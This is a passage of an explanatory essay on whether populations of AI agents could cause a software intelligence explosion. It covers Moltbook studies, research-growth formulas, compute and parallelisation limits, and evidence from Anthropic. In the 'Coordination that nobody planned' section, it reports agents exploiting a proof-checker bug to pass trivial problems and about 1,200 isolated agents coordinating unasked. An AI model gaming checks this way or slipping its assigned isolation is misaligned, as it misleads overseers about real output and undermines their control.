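Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, hosted the largest open population of agents so far, but it had no market for research. It opened on 28 January 2026, and within days the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. Evans and colleagues call Moltbook and OpenClaw, the software behind most of its agents, "embryonic glimpses" of a future in which billions of human and artificial minds interact.

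OpenClaw is a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. It has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. An agent that joins Moltbook adds a checklist item to download a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. The agent then reads the feed, perhaps comments or posts, and stops until the next heartbeat.

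Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account were weak or absent (*Let There Be Claws*, 2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a figure of over two million registered agents. When the security company Wiz examined an exposed database, it found only about 17,000 human accounts behind the first 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per account (Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). The largest dataset, from *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. In that dataset, about 121,000 agents had written a post, roughly 6% of the two million registered.

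Li estimated how much people steered the agents by measuring how regularly each agent posted. An agent that posts on a timer should leave regular gaps between posts, while a person who tells it to post should make the gaps irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average length, so a perfectly regular agent scores 0. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced.

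After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests that people were paying close attention to them.

The 15.3% figure is probably too low, however. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts at random one time in ten, with no human involvement, would score about 0.95 because the gaps between its posts vary so much. That is far above Li's limit for autonomy. Scores above 1 are harder to explain this way, although they could also arise if an agent's habits changed when Moltbook changed its instructions.

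Li also traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous, including a religion based on crustaceans and apparent claims of consciousness, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. For a time, four accounts produced 32% of all comments, until Moltbook intervened and their share fell to 0.5%.

**The agents mostly didn't talk to one another.** Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a thread they had started, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply ever received a reply. The true share of such conversations may be a little lower, because the forum's data feed omits some deeply nested comments. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. By their measure, almost two-thirds of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered.

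*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports short paths between agents across the whole forum, but suggests that their activity may only superficially resemble human exchange. Short paths help a group accumulate knowledge only if ideas persist as agents pass them on. Li measured how quickly the characteristics of an opening post faded as replies moved away from it. In threads that autonomous agents started, half of the effect was gone after 0.72 of a reply level. At that rate, only about 6% would be left after three levels.

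The results on specialisation contradict the theory. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents drifted further from their stated personas as they interacted more, which it calls "the inverse of human specialization".

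The same study did find shared norms. Agents converged on their community's ways of writing and objected when others broke them. They also posted more after receiving many upvotes, but the upvotes seem to have worked against specialisation, since the agents' later posts moved further from their personas. Rewards clearly could change what the agents did, but it is still unclear whether paying them for useful work would have changed it for the better.

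Much of the common behaviour of the agents on Moltbook came from their shared instruction file. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to the file. Software-enforced limits, such as a cap on posting rate, changed behaviour immediately. Advice to stay on topic or upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of posts a day. In this respect, Moltbook was more like one operator giving orders to thousands of machines than a society organising itself.

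The instruction file also shows why Moltbook was a poor test of cooperative self-improvement. The agents kept no memory between sessions, earned nothing for useful work and had no task that required them to work together, so they would have had little reason to divide up their labour. The studies by Li and by Zerhoudi and colleagues measured posts, replies, votes and timing, but not whether any agent became better at a job. Over 80% of the links agents shared led back to Moltbook, which suggests they passed on few outside tools or findings.

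Meta has since bought Moltbook, and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, has joined OpenAI, which said that OpenClaw would remain open source.

### Coordination that nobody planned

Agents with a common task have behaved very differently from one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents began to struggle, one discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace its problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents became whistleblowers without being told to. They pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

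Something similar has happened outside a simulation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated without being asked.

Both groups had a definite goal and a way to score their progress towards it, which Moltbook's agents lacked. That may be why useful information spread through one population and hardly at all through the other, but differences in their models, instructions and the time they had to work could also explain it. Still, these cases make it hard to argue from Moltbook that agents can't organise themselves.

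However, what the mathematical agents shared raised their scores without helping them prove any more mathematics. In a market, the same behaviour would mean selling work that passes the buyer's checks but is otherwise worthless. If successful sellers reinvest their earnings, the cheats can afford more copies of themselves, and the population grows while its useful output falls. More hopefully, Paglieri and colleagues think the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. This gives some support to Evans and colleagues' proposal that developers build institutions for agents.

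Unplanned coordination is only one part of the cooperative self-improvement loop, and none of these populations could complete the whole loop. Moltbook's agents had nothing to sell, the sellers in the Microsoft experiment had fixed roles, and the mathematicians couldn't use a successful proof to pay for more mathematicians.

In a fuller test, researchers would give a population of agents a computing budget and a series of research tasks, and let the agents buy work from one another. Those that earned the most could run more copies of themselves or pay for better tools. For comparison, researchers would give the same budget to a second group that couldn't trade and a third in which a central agent assigned the jobs. Keeping the underlying model and the price of computation constant would separate the effect of trade from that of ordinary AI progress.

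The test would also have to run for several rounds to show whether the gains in useful output per unit of computation kept growing or tailed off.

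## When more agents would make progress accelerate

Even a population of agents that sold research and spent the proceeds on more agents might not cause an explosion. Better software lets the same computers do more research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Economists who study innovation have a formula that compares these two effects, and researchers now apply it to AI.

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that when S doubles, the same job needs half as much computation. Let L be the number of effective researchers, which is the research labour that AI supplies, expressed as a number of human researchers. The growth rate of S is then

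g = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a workforce of fixed size progresses half as fast each time S doubles.

When people do the research, L doesn't depend on S, so a laboratory has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each time S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many agents, so L grows in proportion to S. Replacing L with S in the formula gives

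g ∝ S^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. The table shows the pace of progress when β is 0.4, with the starting pace set to 1.

| λ | r | Pace when S is 10 times higher | 100 times higher | 1,000 times higher |
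|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 16 | 63 |

In these terms, Yudkowsky's argument about AIs that keep doubling the speed of their own computers assumes that λ is 1 and β is 0. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, β and r are both 1.

### Where interaction enters the formula

Suppose someone finds a way of organising agents that makes a group of any size five times as productive. That multiplies c by five, so progress is five times as fast from then on. But r is unchanged, so if progress was going to fade, it still will. This is a level effect. Interaction produces a growth effect only if it changes λ, which means its benefits must grow with the size of the group.

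Interaction between agents could raise or lower λ. If agents duplicate one another's experiments more often as their numbers grow, λ falls. If a larger population lets agents specialise more narrowly, or a shared record stops them from repeating failed experiments, λ rises. In the table, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.6 would turn fading progress into accelerating progress without making any single agent smarter.

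The formula assumes a lot of sharing, because S is a single stock of software that every agent uses. It assumes that when one agent finds a faster training method, all the others immediately run on the better software. If ten thousand copies never merged their results, they would have no common S to improve.

### How many researchers could AI supply?

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a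 tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's systems. It also assumes that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to these agents, leaving none for customers. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes wrote an average of 13 million tokens each in at most 88 hours, or at least 3.5 million a day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would support fewer than three million agents, near the bottom of the range.

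The size of the workforce matters much less than λ. Suppose a company goes from 2,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 20 million. If λ is 0.3, progress becomes 16 times as fast. If λ is 0.6, it becomes 250 times as fast. If λ is 1.4, the average value Chan and colleagues use, it becomes 400,000 times as fast, and the company makes more than a thousand years of progress in a day. That can't be right, so either λ is lower or it falls as the workforce grows.

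### Estimating r from the past

If progress has been steady, growth in the workforce must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Then r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of the workforce. For example, if software quality doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used this idea to estimate r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They had no good count of researchers, so they counted published papers instead and compared the growth in papers in each field with estimates of how quickly its software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

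The estimates of r are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, with its lower end just above the threshold. In the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields. For instance, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. If the full research effort behind language models grew more slowly than the number of papers about them, the true r is higher.

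Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With that λ, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This supports Naam's complaint that some forecasts of an explosion assume very generous returns to extra researchers. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. There is too little data to estimate λ and β reliably on their own, and Ho and Whitfill hope the ratio of the two is more reliable than either exponent.

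### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these averages to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They start from today's pace, with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of S makes progress 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

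Errors in λ and β may cancel out in their ratio, r, which determines whether progress accelerates. They could still make this timetable wrong, because how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

The calculation also can't hold for long, because if each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would finish within 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula breaks down in this way, and that economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord argues that runaway growth of this kind also requires the time between generations of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero.

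The historical r also may not apply to a group of agents, because it describes human researchers, who read one another's papers, move between companies and argue at conferences. Their λ already includes the benefits of that interaction, and nobody knows whether agents would have the same λ. Copies of one model might duplicate more work than people do, but they could also share results faster.

If β depends only on the ideas and not on who looks for them, then with r at 1.39 for people, progress accelerates as long as the agents' λ is at least 72% of the human value. With r at 1.2, it has to be at least 83%. These thresholds depend only on r, not on the exact size of either exponent. A group of agents somewhat worse than people at dividing up research could therefore still cause an explosion, but a group with half the human λ would fall short even with r at 1.9.

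Naam cites OpenAI figures in which experiments grew far more slowly than token use. These figures don't show that agents would miss these thresholds, because they measure neither extra researchers nor progress, and one good idea might contribute more to progress than a hundred routine experiments.

### Agents multiply, but computers don't

So far, r has not included the computers that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that includes them, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while the company's spending on computation grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computation, so they give computation two-thirds of the weight. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

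During a software-only explosion, the number of agents would grow, but the number of computers for experiments would not. In a simple model where each input has a fixed weight, extra agents have only a third of the effect, so r must be divided by three. This puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, with the highest central estimate falling from 1.9 to about 0.6.

This doesn't settle the question, because estimates of software progress differ just as widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from threefold to tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold would raise Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 to about 2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress and therefore underestimated the chance of an explosion.

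The same article points to an error in the other direction. Some of the best software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Measured software progress may therefore depend partly on the growth of training runs. If the company's supply of computers stays fixed, more agents might find good ideas that it can't fully use.

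In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computation, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Ho and Whitfill's summary, labour is a good substitute for computation if small experiments are enough. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the two are strong complements, so adding agents without adding computers achieves little.

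Even a strict bottleneck might leave room for an explosion. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought discusses a bottleneck that would limit software progress to about 30 times its current pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. A year of progress would then take about 12 days. A few months of progress near that pace would still count as an intelligence explosion, even if it couldn't accelerate further.

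The number of computers can grow too. Cunningham and colleagues also model an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more computers and data. This resembles the agents that reinvest their earnings, except that the money buys hardware for research. The loop could sustain an acceleration when software feedback alone is too weak, but they expect it to be slower.

### How far could it go?

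Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reached much the same conclusion as Chan and colleagues, that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The two papers aren't independent, however, because Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the later one with Chan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews similar evidence and is more cautious, calling explosive software growth plausible but the evidence inconclusive.

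Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled the size of an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Like Chan and colleagues, they assume that hardware stays fixed and that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. But they also assume that software has a limit, and guess that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion (10^6 to 10^16) after full automation. The effective computation for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that rate the improvement amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress. They ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, but say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

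Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up needs software to improve only about 360-fold, far below those limits. But returns could decline long before software reached its limit. Suppose λ starts at 1.40 and falls steadily, reaching zero when software has improved by a factor of ten billion. Progress would then stop accelerating after a 600-fold improvement, at about 3.5 times today's pace. So the acceleration could be fairly modest even if r starts well above 1.

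Progress could also accelerate temporarily because agents are better at some parts of the work than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a piece of low-level code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency. Agents can at most double its speed, however many of them work on it. If agents quickly improve all such code but make no progress on model design, the acceleration ends when the easy gains run out.

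### Is the loop strong enough now?

All these estimates of r assume that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that applies to partial automation. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In the past, raising the index by one point has taken roughly 15% better software. So if r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if each new point makes research about 15% more productive.

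Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is no more than about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

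In September 2026, Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be less than twice as strong. Much of the gap could come from how much one trusts people's reports of their own productivity. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain over those 16 points was 1.4 times, it was only about 2% a point, and the loop would have to be about seven times as strong.

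Naam's other evidence concerns how long AI can do research without help. Inside OpenAI, models working without human help completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and about 80% of tasks that would take around 15 minutes. The latter rate was no better in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks, though Naam admits that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. Still, millions of agents would add little if people had to step in every few minutes to help them.

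Anthropic's figures look more impressive, but they depend on what counts as autonomous. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Naam points out that the same data show no tasks in the fully autonomous category. Both descriptions are fair, since Claude was doing much more of the work but people still decided what to work on.

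### The doubling at Anthropic

The best evidence of an actual acceleration comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, after Naam's article. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other sources of error, METR estimated that the true speed-up was around two times but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

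METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The acceleration undermines one of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. He could hardly have known about it, because the finding relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

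There are good reasons to be careful with the figure. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI generally, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster.

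Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that figure and the earlier fourfold one were both accurate, and the newer model scored fewer than eight points higher than the older one, the gain would pass Cunningham and colleagues' 15% test. But METR considers the 12-fold figure very weak evidence. It comes from informal Slack polls, and a company doesn't become 12 times as fast just because its individual employees do.

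A doubling of pace doesn't show that r is above 1, either. That condition concerns what would happen if the supply of computers and people stopped growing, and both have been growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months. A company can greatly enlarge its AI workforce by moving computers from other work, but it can't increase that share 100-fold many times. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in *Iron Makes Iron* that some sceptics make a similar objection, attributing Anthropic's progress to even faster growth in spending on computers.

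Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which means β is positive. An explosion is still possible if λ is larger than β.

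METR's result is also weak evidence about agents working together. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and a thousand researchers with one assistant each could double a laboratory's pace even if the assistants never communicated with each other. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If they do, a laboratory's pace will depend increasingly on the λ of its agents and less on that of its staff.

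## What limits how many agents can usefully work at once

The growth formula relies on an assumption that becomes implausible for very large groups. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many agents always make progress four times as fast, whether a laboratory goes from ten agents to 100 or from a billion to ten billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) argues that a project can use only so many researchers at once, and that adding more beyond this limit contributes nothing.

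Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, so the factory could make use of more engineers.

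The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, meaning anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. A laboratory that has 1,000 agents but can coordinate only 300 gets 300 agents' worth of research, and adding another 10,000 agents doesn't increase that. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, which may be why standard models, including the one Eth and Davidson use, could leave out the limit set by parallelisation technology. That limit may matter much more if AI suddenly makes researchers abundant.

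### Work that has to happen in order

A laboratory can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell imagines a model with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1. With today's storage technology, a device holding every possible version would be too big for light to have crossed since the Big Bang. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and a sensible choice often depends on earlier results.

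Many experiments also consist of steps that have to happen in order. Training adjusts a model's parameters repeatedly, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. With more computers, a laboratory can run more experiments at once, but it needs a technical advance, such as faster chips, to get through a single chain of steps faster.

A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If n workers can divide a share p of a job, and the rest has to happen in order, the job gets faster by a factor of

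1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents. Suppose one agent needs 100 days to produce a new model, with 80 days of work that other agents could share and 20 days of training. Ten agents would finish in 28 days and 1,000 agents in just over 20, but no number of agents could finish in less than 20. The paper also mentions that extra agents could do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. A laboratory could use them to develop several models side by side and keep the best, though each round of training would still take 20 days.

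Agents that operate ordinary computer programs face the same limit. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), splitting up tasks shortened the longest chain of steps by a factor of about 2.2 when the tasks divided well, but only about 1.1 when the steps had a fixed order. Conflicts over shared documents also reduced the gains.

### Coordinating a million researchers

Trammell argues that even when work can be done in parallel, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine their work.

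Copies of one model are badly suited to trying different approaches because they share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Bohr was useful partly because he disagreed with Einstein, which another Einstein would have been less likely to do.

The work of learning from everyone else's results also grows quickly, as it does in a debate. If every agent reads everything, 100 times as many agents have 10,000 times as much reading to do in total. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that evolve programs. When every agent reads the whole shared history, each uses more of its budget for reading as the history grows, and one agent's unchecked conclusion can narrow the search for all of them. The paper's own system, EvoTrias, checks past results and gives each agent only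 those relevant to its task. This is a small example of parallelisation technology, and the paper attributes much of the system's efficiency to running tasks at the same time. However, a rival system whose agents read everything had fewer near-zero scores on one benchmark, perhaps because the agents could use the extra information to repair failures.

Trammell also gives reasons to think AI agents will be much easier to coordinate than people. New agents can start with the same trained parameters and the same information, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. They presumably won't leave to found rival companies. He expects that switching from human to AI researchers will greatly increase, once, the number that can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit.

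Starting from the same parameters makes agents easier to coordinate, but it also makes them think alike. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size, because artificial networks are much easier to reshape than brains. It is unclear whether such a team would be as easy to coordinate as identical copies.

### How fast the limit has to rise

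Whether this stops an explosion depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual models still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

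A simplified version of the growth formula, much cruder than Trammell's own model, gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the number of agents that a laboratory can use at once grows only as S^φ, where S is software quality and φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in software lets the laboratory run 100 times as many agents but use only ten times as many. The pace of progress is then

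g ∝ S^(λφ − β)

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, progress accelerates only if φ is above two-thirds. The table sets the starting pace to 1. Its last row is for logarithmic returns to agents.

| How the useful workforce grows | Pace when S is 10 times higher | 100 times higher | 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With every extra agent (φ = 1) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| φ = 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| φ = 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
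| φ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic returns | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The returns to research effort, r, are 1.5 in each of the first four rows, yet progress accelerates in only two of them. Historical estimates of r therefore can't show on their own whether progress will accelerate. Trammell still finds them useful for ruling out an explosion with fixed inputs, which fails in his model too if software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown.

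### If returns to agents are logarithmic

The last row of the table follows from Naam's reading of the experiments on larger teams, which is that their returns on hard problems are logarithmic at best. If the number of agents grows in proportion to S, the formula becomes

g = c · (1 + ln S) · S^(−0.4)

The pace of progress rises at first, peaking at 37% above its starting level when software has improved about 4.5-fold. After that, extra agents can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The pace falls back to its starting level after about a 57-fold improvement and keeps falling.

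Chan and colleagues' figure for today's pace is a doubling of software efficiency every 4.5 months. If we start from that pace, progress is fastest after about eight months and returns to its starting pace after 21 months. By then efficiency has improved 57-fold, which would take 26 months at a constant pace. The temporary speedup therefore saves about five months, which is far from an explosion.

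This outcome would be very hard to recognise early, because until software has improved nearly fivefold, progress is faster with logarithmic returns than in the top row of the table, where every extra agent is useful and the acceleration never ends.

The logarithmic formula wouldn't apply if agents could work on many separate problems, because adding agents would then help much more than it does on one hard problem. The formula also assumes that software progress only adds agents and never improves them. If each agent's research also became more productive in proportion to S^0.4, that would exactly cancel the rising difficulty of ideas, leaving g = c · (1 + ln S), which rises forever.

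Ord studies growth of this last kind, which eventually outpaces any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In his example, the number of AI researchers is A, and weak spillovers between them make each one's contribution proportional to log A, so total progress is proportional to A · log A. A logarithm can therefore describe a severe limit on a group, if total progress is proportional to log A alone, or a modest bonus from working in one, if the logarithm multiplies A as it does here.

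### The time it takes to go round the loop

AI improves in steps, but formulas like these treat improvement as continuous. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", and he shows that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

In Yudkowsky's argument about faster computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would finish in a finite time. If generations instead took 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, and so on (six months divided by the number of the generation), the times would still shrink towards zero, but their sum would grow without limit, so infinitely many generations would never finish. With a minimum generation time of, say, a week, at most 52 generations could fit into a year.

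The size of each improvement matters little. Infinitely many improvements can add up to infinity even if each is smaller than the last, as long as they don't shrink too quickly, but a finite number of improvements has a finite total, however large they are.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Developing better training methods takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but Ord expects such fast loops to stall if the model itself never changes.

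He finds it plausible that, if each generation improves AI by a constant factor, an explosion would go through several phases. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it eventually levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

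A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows an intelligence explosion. If software efficiency doubled in every generation and each generation took at least a month, efficiency could still improve 4,096-fold in a year. By Chan and colleagues' figure, it now improves about sixfold a year.

More agents can shorten a generation only by splitting up the work that can be done in parallel. In the example with 20 days of training, they could cut the generation time from 100 days to 20, and any further cut would require faster chips or shorter training runs. Agents might well develop both, but that depends on how good their ideas are as well as on how many agents there are.

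### Tasks that agents can't do

The growth formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

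Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do, so improving it amounts to having more agents. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, agents finish their tasks ever faster and then wait for people to do the rest, while improving capability alone spreads the same agents over more tasks.

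His model estimates how much the tasks that only people can do would hold back an unlimited supply of agents. With his central assumptions, if AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited agents would raise research capacity to about six times what the human staff could manage alone. If AI could do 90% of tasks, capacity would rise to about 370 times that level. These limits are fairly generous because the model lets extra work on one task partly make up for a shortage on another. Without that assumption, the limits would be two and ten times, as in Amdahl's law.

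However, when Tadepalli fits the model to recent data, he finds that tasks AI can't do are the less likely obstacle. He uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, to estimate how quickly those tasks are disappearing. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work that only people could do. The returns to research need to be above 1 for both kinds of progress, and his central estimates are 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency.

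These estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He combines estimates of efficiency progress that range from about 9% to more than threefold a year, and learning the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

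His model also leaves out Trammell's limit, because λ stays the same however many agents there are, and it leaves out the computers needed for experiments. Including either could only make an explosion less likely. But the model treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best people can as only more efficient, which may understate how much such AI would help.

Agents with longer time horizons may still not be able to automate every kind of research task. METR measures the horizon on tasks with a known way to judge success, but choosing a good approach to an open question and recognising a convincing answer are much harder to score. If an agent can't tell which of its findings would convince an expert, somebody else will have to judge all the papers that a thousand copies of it produce.

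### When computers are scarcer than agents

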